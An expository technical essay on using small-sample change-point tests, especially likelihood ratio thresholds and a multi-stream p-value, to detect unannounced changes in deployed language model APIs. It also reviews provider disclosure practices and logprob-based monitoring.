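# Change-point alarms on short windows: can small-sample likelihood ratio tests detect unannounced changes in deployed AI models?

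## Silent updates and the parts of an alarm

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether, and when, the distribution of a series of observations has changed. The time of the change is called the change-point. These questions arise for commercial AI because most people use large language models that run on a provider's servers, which they reach through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. The provider can alter what runs on those servers at any time, and users see only the answers, so an outsider who suspects a change has to infer it from them. Much of the theory for setting alarm thresholds assumes large samples, but someone who queries a model once an hour and wants to react within a day has only 24 readings.

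### Changes that nobody announces

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use the term "silent update" for any change to an AI system already in service that makes a material difference to the behaviour users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Intention plays no part in the definition, so an accident can qualify. They sort changes into three layers:

- The model layer holds the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Providers alter them by training further, by distillation (training one model to imitate another) or by quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision).
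- The system layer holds everything around the weights, such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), safety classifiers, retrieval, tools, and the routing rules that determine which model answers.
- The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and swaps of model in mid-conversation.

Several recent cases belong to the system layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that degraded Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in spring 2026 while the API stayed unaffected. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added a system prompt line limiting the length of answers, and a later evaluation showed a 3% drop. The first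 change was not strictly silent, since a dialog in the product explained it, but the bug was silent because Anthropic itself did not know about it.

Routing can also replace the model. Anthropic's own apps sent some prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had also covertly limited Fable 5's use for AI research, a policy it then withdrew. Some changes affect only part of the traffic. InfoQ (2025) relayed Anthropic's account of a routing error that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Of 24 test requests sent in that hour, only about four would have been misrouted.

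### What providers let outsiders check

Monitoring would matter less if documentation showed which model was running. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, to find out whether it does. The scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. It has twenty-nine questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies, and the link between safety evaluations and served versions, plus four more for hosts. One rater scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The nine model companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

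Those totals depend on one person's judgement and on how the questions are weighted. A more informative result is that none of the nine providers publishes anything that lets an outsider verify that the model behind the API is the one in the safety evaluation. The raters searched for counterexamples to each finding of this kind, which makes it more reliable than the ranking. All nine companies expose versioned names and seven publish quantitative safety results, but even a dated name in an API response is only the provider's claim about which model is running. Anthropic comes closest. It names the snapshot it evaluated, and its *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind an ID stays constant for as long as the ID exists. The promise excludes aliases, which can point to different versions over time. It also covers only the model, and the Claude Code episode happened in the layer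 above it.

Hosts have the technical means to let evaluators check whether a deployed model has changed. Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its files. Contracts can also hinder evaluators, since six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit or could discourage independent benchmarking.

A deployed model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek offered its main chat model as `deepseek-chat`, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists them, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. It also shows that in April 2026 the name pointed to V4-Flash and was set to be retired in July. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek moved `deepseek-flash` to a new version and told customers to keep using the same name. DeepSeek announced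 all of these changes, so they are not silent updates in the strict sense, but software that checks only the model's name would have missed them.

As a remedy, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large shift in measured capability or refusal behaviour, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A change to a component such as the system prompt or the routing would require a logged notice within a fixed period. The third trigger, for drift, would require the provider to update its documentation when a model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a "calibrated threshold". Their numbers are illustrative, and they do not settle how to calibrate the threshold. Enforcing the drift trigger would require a rule that separates real changes from noise with a known error rate.

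### From a prompt to an alarm

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a very simple monitoring stream to watch endpoints, each of which is one model that one provider serves at one address. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word, in return. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These logarithms, called logprobs, served as the scores.

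An unchanged model does not return the same logprobs every time. Servers process requests in batches, the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may land on different hardware. Checking for equality would therefore raise alarms constantly. Chauvin and colleagues instead compare two groups of readings, an earlier one that serves as the baseline (the behaviour before any change) and a recent one. They average each token's logprob within each group, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average those differences over the $n$ tokens:

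$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

$S$ is the statistic, a single number that tends to grow when the model changes. An alarm follows when it passes a threshold. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the general rule as

$$\tau=\inf\{t\ge 1: W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t)>b\}$$

where the $Z$s are the scores so far, $W_t$ is the statistic, $b$ is the threshold and $\tau$ is the time of the first alarm. The scores could equally be refusal rates or users' corrections.

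Comparing readings from before and after a change requires knowing when the change happened. When the date is unknown, a change-point test takes a window of recent readings and tries every position where the change could fall. A window of 24 readings has 23 such positions. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better a statistical model with a change fits the data than one without a change.

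For any statistic, the alarm threshold is based on how large the statistic gets under the null hypothesis that nothing has happened. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines this null as equality of the model's parameters, whereas the 2025 paper defines it as equality of the output distributions. New server hardware can change the output distributions without changing the parameters, so an alarm alone does not show whether the parameters or something else changed.

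A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Suppose one token's logprob is −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52 on three occasions, and later −0.57, −0.60 and −0.63. The averages differ by 0.10. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and all 20 ways of splitting the six readings into two groups of three are equally likely. Only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is a permutation test, the kind the 2025 paper uses. It needs no large-sample theory, but it assumes that the order of readings from an unchanged model carries no information.

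Comparing three readings with three others can never produce a p-value below 0.10, even if the provider has swapped in an entirely different model. With four readings in each group, the p-value can be as low as about 0.03, and with ten in each group, about 1 in 92,000.

### How often the alarm is wrong

Suppose the check runs every hour and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less. If the p-value is accurate, the false-alarm rate per check, the probability that one check raises an alarm when nothing has changed, is about 1%. The false-alarm probability over a period is the probability of at least one false alarm during that period. If the checks are independent, it equals $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ for $m$ checks at rate $\alpha$, which is 21% after one day (24 checks) and more than 99.9% after thirty days (720 checks).

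Engineers often quote the average run length instead, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing changes. *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* gives the conversion for a constant rate: *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) sets the chance of a false alarm at each observation, given none before, to $\alpha$, and the average run length is then $1/\alpha$. For hourly checks:

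| False-alarm rate per check | Average run length | Probability of a false alarm in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 4 days | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 720 | 30 days | 63% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 19 months | 5% |

The middle row is easy to misread. If the average run length is thirty days, a false alarm is more likely than not within the first thirty days. The terminology can also confuse readers, because *E-detectors* (2022) defines "false alarm rate" as the reciprocal of the average run length, which matches the rate per check only when that rate is constant. Overlap also complicates the arithmetic. Two adjacent groups of 24 readings share 47 of their 48 readings with the pair an hour later, so the checks are far from independent.

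The bottom row shows what is required to meet a modest target of one false alarm per endpoint in twenty months of monitoring. A permutation test needs at least nine readings on each side to produce a p-value that small.

A higher threshold lowers a check's power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when a change has occurred. Users experience lower power as a longer detection delay, the time between the change and the alarm. If each check after a change had a power of 0.2, independently of the others, the alarm would take five checks on average. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) averages the delay over the cases with no alarm before the change, and observes that methods that limit the probability of a false alarm, and not just the average run length, often react more slowly.

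### A good AUC is not a threshold

Papers on detecting model changes mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a test scores a changed model above an unchanged one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three comparisons with an unchanged model give statistics of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three with a changed model give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The changed model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.45 gives no false alarms and catches two of the three changes. The AUC depends only on how the statistics rank, so it would still be 0.89 on a noisier endpoint where every statistic doubles. With the threshold still at 0.45, however, the larger statistics would cause a false alarm in one of the three unchanged comparisons.

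AUC also averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use for hourly checks. The logprob method reached an AUC of 0.915 on deliberately altered models, in an experiment where Chauvin and colleagues compared each original model with itself 1,000 times. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, 1,000 comparisons would produce an average of 0.07 false alarms. An experiment of that size can show that the method separates altered models from originals well without establishing which threshold would usually avoid false alarms for a month.

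Both teams therefore needed a second rule for live services. In the 2025 work, the statistic had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. For the 2026 method, which samples output tokens and needs no logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues required the distance from the baseline to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. These rules are sensible guards against noise, but neither has a stated false-alarm probability, and the second delays detection by four days.

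### Why the windows are short

DailyBench, a project that ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues estimated that a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $332 with 100 algebra questions, $146 with 25 prompts and longer answers, and $0.14 with their single letter. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, so the ten new readings for one of their tests take ten hours to arrive. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs.

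Spending more money allows more readings per hour, but it doesn't make old readings informative about a recent change. With hourly readings, a 24-hour average includes only three readings from the new model three hours after a change, so it has moved an eighth of the way to the new level. A six-hour average has moved halfway, though it fluctuates twice as much if the readings are independent.

The changes can also be brief. The three in Claude Code lasted 34, 15 and 4 days before Anthropic reversed or fixed them, and the company found the first complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Someone testing the tool once a day would have had about four readings under the faulty system prompt. Even with hourly tests, an alarm within the first day would have had to rely on at most 24 readings.

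## Large-sample thresholds for the likelihood ratio test

A test that tries all 23 possible change points in a day of hourly readings needs a single threshold for the whole search. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly by deriving asymptotic thresholds, which assume that the number of readings grows without limit. On short windows, an asymptotic threshold can be more than twice as high as it should be. The simplest case is a single stream of readings with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, in which only the average can change.

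### The statistic at one position

*Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) starts from $n$ independent readings $X_1,\dots,X_n$, each equal to a mean plus Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. Under the null hypothesis, all the readings share one mean. Under the alternative, the mean changes once, after reading $\tau$, where $\tau$ can be any integer from 1 to $n-1$.

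The likelihood of a model is the probability density that it assigns to the data. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the likelihood equals a constant minus $1/(2\sigma^2)$ times the sum of squared distances between the readings and their means. The best-fitting mean for any stretch of readings is therefore their average. The likelihood ratio statistic at $\tau$ is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the best model with a change there and the best model without one:

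$$LR_\tau=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-\bar X)^2-\sum_{i=1}^{\tau}(X_i-\bar X_{\text{old}})^2-\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{n}(X_i-\bar X_{\text{new}})^2\right]$$

The bracket is the drop in squared error from fitting separate averages before and after $\tau$. The total scatter of the readings equals the scatter within the two groups plus the scatter between their averages, so the within-group terms cancel and leave

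$$LR_\tau=\frac{\tau(n-\tau)}{n}\cdot\frac{(\bar X_{\text{old}}-\bar X_{\text{new}})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This is a squared difference of means, scaled by a factor that comes from the variance of the difference, $\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{n-\tau}\right)=\sigma^2\frac{n}{\tau(n-\tau)}$. If nothing has changed, dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. $LR_\tau$ is the square of that variable, so it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 with probability 5%. With Gaussian noise, this result is exact even for two readings.

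The earlier permutation test used six logprobs: −0.48, −0.50, −0.52, −0.57, −0.60 and −0.63. The averages of the first three and the last three differ by 0.10, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, $LR_3=\frac{3\times3}{6}\times\frac{0.01}{0.0025}=6.0$. If the tester had known in advance that any change would come after the third reading, the p-value would be 0.014.

### Why the maximum is not chi-squared

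When the date of the change is unknown, the test uses the largest value over all candidate positions, $\max_\tau LR_\tau$. For the six logprobs the five values are 2.4, 4.3, 6.0, 5.1 and 3.1. The maximum is still 6.0, but a value that large is more likely to arise by chance when the test covers five positions, so the true p-value is between 0.014 and 0.07.

Wilks proved in 1938 that likelihood ratio statistics approach a chi-squared distribution as the sample grows. His theorem does not apply when the date of the change is unknown, even with an extra degree of freedom for the date, for reasons Brazzale and Mameli (2023) explain in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*. Wilks's proof approximates the log-likelihood by a smooth curve around the true parameter values. But $\tau$ takes only whole-number values, so the log-likelihood has no slope in that direction. And if nothing has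 changed, every position describes the same model, so there is no true $\tau$ for the estimate to approach as data accumulate. In an early case of this problem, the economist Richard Quandt conjectured in 1958 that a related test for a switch between two regression lines had a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two years later, his own simulations with 20, 40 and 60 observations showed that the distribution depended on the number of observations.

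The correlations between positions show how the maximum behaves instead. The covariance formula in *Tests for a Change-Point* (James, James and Siegmund, 1985) implies that the scaled differences at positions $s<t$ have correlation $\sqrt{\frac{s(n-t)}{t(n-s)}}$. With 100 readings, positions 50 and 51 have a correlation of 0.98 and are practically the same test, while positions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.70. Close to the start, the correlation depends almost entirely on the ratio $s/t$, so moving from position 1 to 2 adds about as much new randomness as moving from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. The same holds at the other end. The number of such doublings grows like $\log n$, and the largest of $k$ independent squared normals grows like $2\log k$. The maximum therefore grows like $2\log\log n$, which is extremely slow but means that it never settles on a fixed distribution.

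Brazzale and Mameli describe how Hawkins derived the exact finite-sample distribution of the maximum in 1977. He summed, over every position $\tau$, the probability density that the statistic at $\tau$ equals a given height while the statistics at all other positions stay below it. Once the value at $\tau$ is fixed, the values before and after it are independent, so a recursion can handle each side separately. It is even easier to simulate the threshold, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz do by generating many series of pure noise, computing the maximum for each and taking the 95th percentile. With running totals of the data, computing the statistic at every position in a series takes only about $n$ operations in all.

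### Gumbel, Bonferroni and 2 log n

The classic asymptotic threshold comes from a theorem of Yao and Davis. If $M_n$ is the square root of $\max_\tau LR_\tau$, then after rescaling it approaches a Gumbel distribution, a common limit for the largest of many random quantities:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\left\{\frac{M_n-b_n}{a_n}\le u\right\}=\exp\left(-\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}e^{-u}\right)$$

$$a_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\log\log n}},\qquad b_n=\frac{1}{a_n}+\frac{a_n}{2}\log\log\log n$$

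All logarithms are natural. For $n=100$, $a_n$ is 0.572 and $b_n$ is 1.869. Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 gives $u=3.09$, so the threshold for $M_n$ is $1.869+0.572\times3.09=3.64$. Squaring this gives a threshold of about 13.2 for the likelihood ratio statistic.

The Bonferroni bound is cruder and needs no limit. The probability that at least one position exceeds a threshold $c$ cannot be larger than the sum of the probabilities for the individual positions:

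$$\Pr\left(\max_\tau LR_\tau>c\right)\le(n-1)\Pr(\chi^2_1>c)$$

With 99 positions, limiting the overall false-alarm rate to 5% requires each position to have a probability of 0.05/99 of exceeding the threshold, which gives $c\approx12.1$. This bound holds for every sample size and every pattern of correlation. A threshold of 12.1 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, so the Gumbel threshold of 13.2 must be too strict. By the same inequality, its false-alarm rate is at most 2.7%.

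Bonferroni itself is too strict because it counts 99 separate chances, and most of them nearly coincide. James and colleagues derived a formula that takes the correlations into account and treats the readings as separate steps in time. They checked it on 40 readings, searching positions 5 to 35 for a change in one direction only. The formula gave a false-alarm probability of 0.025, and 2,500 simulated series gave 0.0239. Doubled to cover changes in both directions, it puts the 5% threshold for 100 readings at about 9.5. The differences matter more at the low false-alarm rates that hourly monitoring requires:

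| False-alarm rate per check, 100 readings | Gumbel threshold | Bonferroni threshold | Threshold from James and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 20.9 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| 0.1% | 34.7 | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 in 14,000 | 54.8 | 24.6 | 22.8 |

Bonferroni gets relatively better as the false-alarm rate falls. The Gumbel threshold gets much worse, because the limit theorem behind it describes the bulk of the distribution for very large $n$, and its exponential tail is far heavier than the Gaussian tail of the actual statistic. The Gumbel threshold is also too high on shorter windows. For 24 readings at a 5% false-alarm rate, it is 13.0, compared with 9.4 for Bonferroni.

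Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz saw the same effect when they compared the Gumbel thresholds with simulated ones at the 5%, 1% and 0.1% levels for a range of sample sizes. The Gumbel thresholds were roughly twice what they should have been. The simulated thresholds rose very slowly with $n$, as expected from the $2\log\log n$ argument.

A popular shortcut sets the threshold at $2\log n$. The Bonferroni bound then shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so false alarms disappear in the limit. But the bound is approximately $1/\sqrt{\pi\log n}$, which is still 15% for a million readings. At realistic sample sizes, the rule's false-alarm rate depends on $n$. James and colleagues' formula gives about 6% for 100 readings, where $2\log n$ is 9.2, and about 12% for 24 readings, where it is 6.4. Someone who tuned the rule on records of 100 readings and then applied it to a single day of hourly data would get about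 twice as many false alarms per check.

### Searching only the recent past

A test meant to catch only recent changes can leave older candidate positions out of its search. Barnett (2023), in *Non-asymptotic inference for multivariate change point detection*, takes this approach in psychiatry, where software tracks patients' behaviour through their phones and a warning helps only if it arrives within days. The search covers only candidate positions that leave between $m_0$ and $m_1$ readings after the change.

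For this kind of search Barnett extended an approximation from the work of David Siegmund, one of the authors of the 1985 report, to several streams at once. For a single stream it reduces to

$$\Pr\left(\max LR_\tau\ge b^2\right)\approx b\,\varphi(b)\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0},\qquad \varphi(b)=\frac{e^{-b^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The theorem behind it requires the threshold $b$ to grow without limit and the search range to become a vanishing fraction of the whole record, so that $m_1/n$ goes to zero. It also requires $m_0$ and $m_1$ to grow in proportion to $b^2$, so that even the most recent candidate position has many readings after it.

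That last condition fails in monitoring, and a longer baseline doesn't help because the record length $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. If the search always covers the past six readings, $m_1$ stays at six however long the record is. Barnett points out that following a patient for longer doesn't make the approximation any more accurate.

The formula is unreliable when the search covers few positions. If it covers only one, $m_0=m_1$, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a false-alarm probability of zero at every threshold, when the correct value is the chi-squared probability given earlier. The formula also gives the same 5% threshold, 7.3, for a search over the last 1 to 6 readings as for one over the last 10 to 60, because it depends only on the ratio $m_1/m_0$, even though the first search has 6 candidate positions and the second has 51. Bonferroni gives 7.0 for the 6 positions,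 so the formula is too strict there. At $m_0=0$, Barnett's notation for a search of the most recent week, the logarithm is undefined. With several streams the formula can instead be too lenient, and Barnett's simulations of that case produced too many false alarms.

The formula depends only on the ratio because it replaces the readings with Brownian motion, a continuous path with no smallest step. This path can cross the threshold and return between two readings, which real data cannot do. In an example with 40 readings, James and colleagues found that the Brownian formula gave a false-alarm probability of 0.041, compared with 0.0239 in simulation. They found that it often overestimates this probability by 40 to 100%. Their more accurate formula accounts for the jumps between readings with a correction factor of roughly $e^{-0.583x}$, where $x$ measures the size of one step relative to the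 threshold.

Large-sample reasoning can work on small samples if it accounts for the data arriving in separate steps. Fang, Li and Siegmund (2016), in *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models*, applied the same correction to a harder search, which also tries every possible stretch of data on either side of the change. With 25 readings, their formula gave a false-alarm probability of 0.050, and 10,000 simulations gave 0.052. Accuracy was worse for some restricted searches. With 500 readings and between 3 and 100 on each side of the candidate position, the formula gave 0.054 and simulation gave 0.043. The theorem doesn't guarantee good results at 25 readings, and Fang and colleagues used simulation to find where the formula could be trusted.

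### Why recent changes are hard to detect

A correct threshold controls false alarms, but whether the test notices a real change depends on how far the change pushes the statistic. Suppose the mean shifts by $\Delta$ after reading $\tau_0$. The scaled difference at that position is still normal with variance 1, but its average is now $\sqrt{\lambda}$ instead of zero, where

$$\lambda=\frac{\tau_0(n-\tau_0)}{n}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

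The statistic at the true change point has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with noncentrality parameter $\lambda$. The probability that it exceeds a threshold $c$ is close to $\Phi(\sqrt\lambda-\sqrt c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The maximum over all positions is at least as large as the value at the true one, so this probability is a lower bound on the power.

Since $\lambda$ is proportional to $n$ and to the square of $\Delta$, a change half as large requires four times as much data. The position matters just as much. For 100 readings, a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 9.5:

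| Readings since the change | $\lambda$ | Probability of exceeding the threshold at the true position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 97% |
| 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 6 | 5.6 | 24% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2% |

A longer baseline hardly improves the lower rows. With $h$ readings since the change, $\lambda$ can never exceed $h\Delta^2/\sigma^2$, however many readings came before. For three readings the ceiling is 3, and the 97 earlier readings already bring $\lambda$ to 2.9. Most of the noise in the comparison comes from the average of the new readings, and only more new readings can reduce it. Restricting the search to the last six candidate positions helps more. It lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 7.0 and raises the chance of an alarm after three readings from 8% to 18%.

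Simulated power is somewhat higher than the lower bound, because noise sometimes pushes the statistic at a neighbouring position over the threshold when the statistic at the true position falls short. James and colleagues simulated a one-standard-deviation shift in 40 readings, with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The test detected 72% of changes in the middle, 57% of those ten readings from an end and 32% of those five readings from an end, where the lower bound is about 20%.

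An overly strict threshold can miss most changes, even those in the middle of the window, where they are easiest to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, the threshold from James and colleagues' formula detects a one-standard-deviation shift in the middle of 100 readings with a probability of 59%, compared with 52% for the Bonferroni threshold and under 1% for the Gumbel threshold. Bonferroni is therefore a reasonable default for one stream, but the Gumbel threshold is too strict to be useful at this rate.

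False alarms also concentrate near the beginning and end of the data, and a recent change would appear near the end. When Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series of 10,000 readings without a change, the false alarms clustered heavily in these two regions, because positions there are less correlated and so there are more independent chances for noise to cause an alarm. Noise with heavier tails than the Gaussian added more false alarms in their simulations, mostly in the same regions. At the last candidate position, the "new average" is a single reading, so one outlier is enough to cause an alarm.

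The usual remedy is to require a minimum number of readings on each side of the change. Martin, Brook and colleagues also monitor patients through their phones, and in *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection* (2026) they require at least two days of data after a candidate change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz reduced the excess from heavy tails with a minimum of 25 readings. For someone who queries a model once an hour, a minimum of 25 would delay every alarm by at least a day and leave no candidate positions in a window of 24 readings.

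## A p-value for short windows: method and simulations

Barnett's p-value is designed for searches with only a handful of new readings. It accounts for the actual number of candidate positions and makes no large-sample assumption about them. It also combines several streams of readings, which partly makes up for the information a short window lacks.

### From several streams to one p-value

A monitor records $q$ features at each of $n$ times. Barnett's features are daily summaries of a patient's behaviour, such as hours spent at home. For a language model, they could be the logprobs of five tokens. Each reading of a feature is that feature's mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and after reading $k$ the mean of feature $i$ shifts by $\delta_i$. Under the null hypothesis, every shift is zero. The statistical model assumes that the variance is known and that the noise is independent across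 time and across features. These are strong assumptions for real data.

For one feature and one candidate position, the scaled difference between the new and old averages is

$$U_{ik}=\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\,\left(\bar Y_{i,\text{new}}-\bar Y_{i,\text{old}}\right)$$

Its square is the likelihood ratio statistic for a single stream. Adding the squares over the features and taking the largest sum over the recent positions gives the test statistic:

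$$Z_k=\sum_{i=1}^{q}U_{ik}^2,\qquad Q=\max_{n-m_1\le k\le n-m_0}Z_k$$

If nothing has changed, each $Z_k$ has a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom, for any sample size. The difficulty is again finding the distribution of their maximum. For daily data, Barnett searches the past week by setting $m_0=0$ and $m_1=6$. A change after the last reading would leave no new readings to average, so this search has six usable positions, with one to six readings after the change.

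The next step uses the correlation between $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ for positions $s<t$. Its exact value is $\frac{s(n-t)}{t(n-s)}$, the square of the correlation between the scaled differences at those positions. Barnett drops the factor $s/t$, which is close to 1 when both positions are near the end of a long record. The remaining factor, $\frac{n-t}{n-s}$, depends only on the number of readings after each position. The approximate correlation is 1/2 for positions with one and two readings after them, 5/6 for five and six, and 1/6 for one and six.

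A chi-squared distribution with several correlated copies is awkward to work with, so Barnett converts each statistic to a normal score:

$$Z_k^*=\Phi^{-1}\{F_q(Z_k)\}$$

Here $F_q$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The conversion preserves order, so the position with the largest $Z_k$ also has the largest $Z_k^*$. The p-value is the probability that at least one of six correlated standard normal variables reaches the largest observed score. Standard software can calculate it by numerical integration. The correlations can come from a first-order formula or from simulated series that contain no change.

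Suppose that five logprobs give a largest $Z_k$ of 15 in a record of 100 readings. A chi-squared variable with five degrees of freedom stays below 15 with probability 0.9896, so the normal score is 2.31. If the position had been fixed in advance, the p-value would be 0.0104. The new method's p-value is about 0.044, the probability that at least one of six normal variables with the correlations above reaches 2.31. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.0104 by six to get 0.062, so at the 5% level the new method raises an alarm and Bonferroni doesn't.

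The method's p-value and the true p-value both lie between the single-position value and the Bonferroni value, whatever the correlations. The only approximation is treating the scores as jointly normal, which they need not be even though each is exactly normal.

### False-alarm rates in simulation

To test the p-values, Barnett generated 10,000 series without a change in each of 24 settings and counted how often each method gave a p-value below 0.05. The series had 5, 10 or 50 features and 30, 100, 365 or 1,000 readings. For the one-week search, the false-alarm rates ranged as follows over the four lengths:

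| Features | Asymptotic formula | Correlations from first-order formula | Correlations from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.3–14.4% | 3.4–4.2% | 4.1–4.5% |
| 10 | 16.3–34.0% | 3.0–4.8% | 4.2–4.8% |
| 50 | 32.9–34.0% | 3.8–5.0% | 4.5–5.0% |

With 10,000 runs, chance moves a rate of 5% by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. The rates for five features are therefore below 5% by more than chance would explain, while most of the rates for fifty features are indistinguishable from 5%. The method works about as well with 30 readings as with 1,000, which is expected because the six recent positions are nearly the same in both cases.

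Barnett attributes the shortfall to the normal approximation. In a rough calculation with five features, a statistic that passes the 5% threshold at the position with one new reading has about a one in five chance of also passing at the position with two. For two normal variables with the same correlation, the chance is about one in seven. Large values therefore cluster more often than the approximation assumes, which leaves fewer separate chances for a false alarm and makes the p-values slightly too large. With fifty features, each $Z_k$ is a sum of many terms, so it is closer to normal.

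The second search covered positions with between $\sqrt n/2$ and $\sqrt n$ readings after them, which is 16 positions when $n$ is 1,000. Simulated correlations again gave false-alarm rates between 3.5% and 5.0%. The first-order formula did much worse. With five features, its false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% at 30 readings to 17.3% at 1,000.

The larger number of correlations in this search, which Barnett points to, is a weak explanation for the errors because the method calculates the correlations from a formula. The factor $s/t$ that the formula leaves out is at least 0.98 at $n=1{,}000$, so the two sets of correlations should nearly agree. The first-order formula is also printed upside down in one place in the paper, as $(n-j_1)/(n-j_2)$ for $j_1<j_2$, which would make every correlation greater than 1. If the simulations used that version, it might account for the errors. In any case, simulated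 correlations are the safer choice, and Barnett uses them in the rest of the paper.

### The asymptotic column does not match its formula

The case for a new p-value rests partly on the poor performance of the old one. For $q$ features, Barnett's asymptotic formula is

$$\Pr(Q\ge b^2)\approx\frac{\ln(m_1/m_0)}{2^{q/2}\,\Gamma(q/2)}\,b^q e^{-b^2/2}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Like the single-stream version, it is undefined for the one-week search, where $m_0=0$. Read as a limit, it gives an infinite probability at every threshold, and a test based on it would never raise an alarm. Yet the reported false-alarm rates for that search are 13% to 34%.

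Setting $m_0$ to 1 instead of 0, since at least one reading must follow a change, doesn't explain these rates. The formula then gives a 5% threshold of 17.4 for five features. A single position exceeds this threshold with probability 0.0038, so the false-alarm rate across six positions is at most 2.3%. For fifty features, the same calculation gives a bound below 1%.

The second search has no division by zero, since $m_1/m_0$ is always 2, but its reported false-alarm rate is also inconsistent with the formula. With fifty features, the formula puts the 5% threshold at about 80.4, which a chi-squared variable with fifty degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 0.0042. When $n$ is 30, the search covers only changes followed by between 2.7 and 5.5 readings, so it tests three positions. The false-alarm rate therefore can't exceed 1.3%, whatever the correlations between positions, but Barnett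 reports 19.7%. Even a search of all 29 positions in the record could not exceed about 12% at that threshold. To reach 19.7% with three positions, the threshold would have to be about 66 or lower.

This entry is not an isolated slip. The same bound rules out seven of the twelve asymptotic rates for the second search, including all four with fifty features:

| Features | Readings | Positions | Highest possible rate under the printed formula | Reported rate |
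|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 3 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 30 | 3 | 1.3% | 19.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 6 | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| 50 | 365 | 10 | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 16 | 6.7% | 13.8% |

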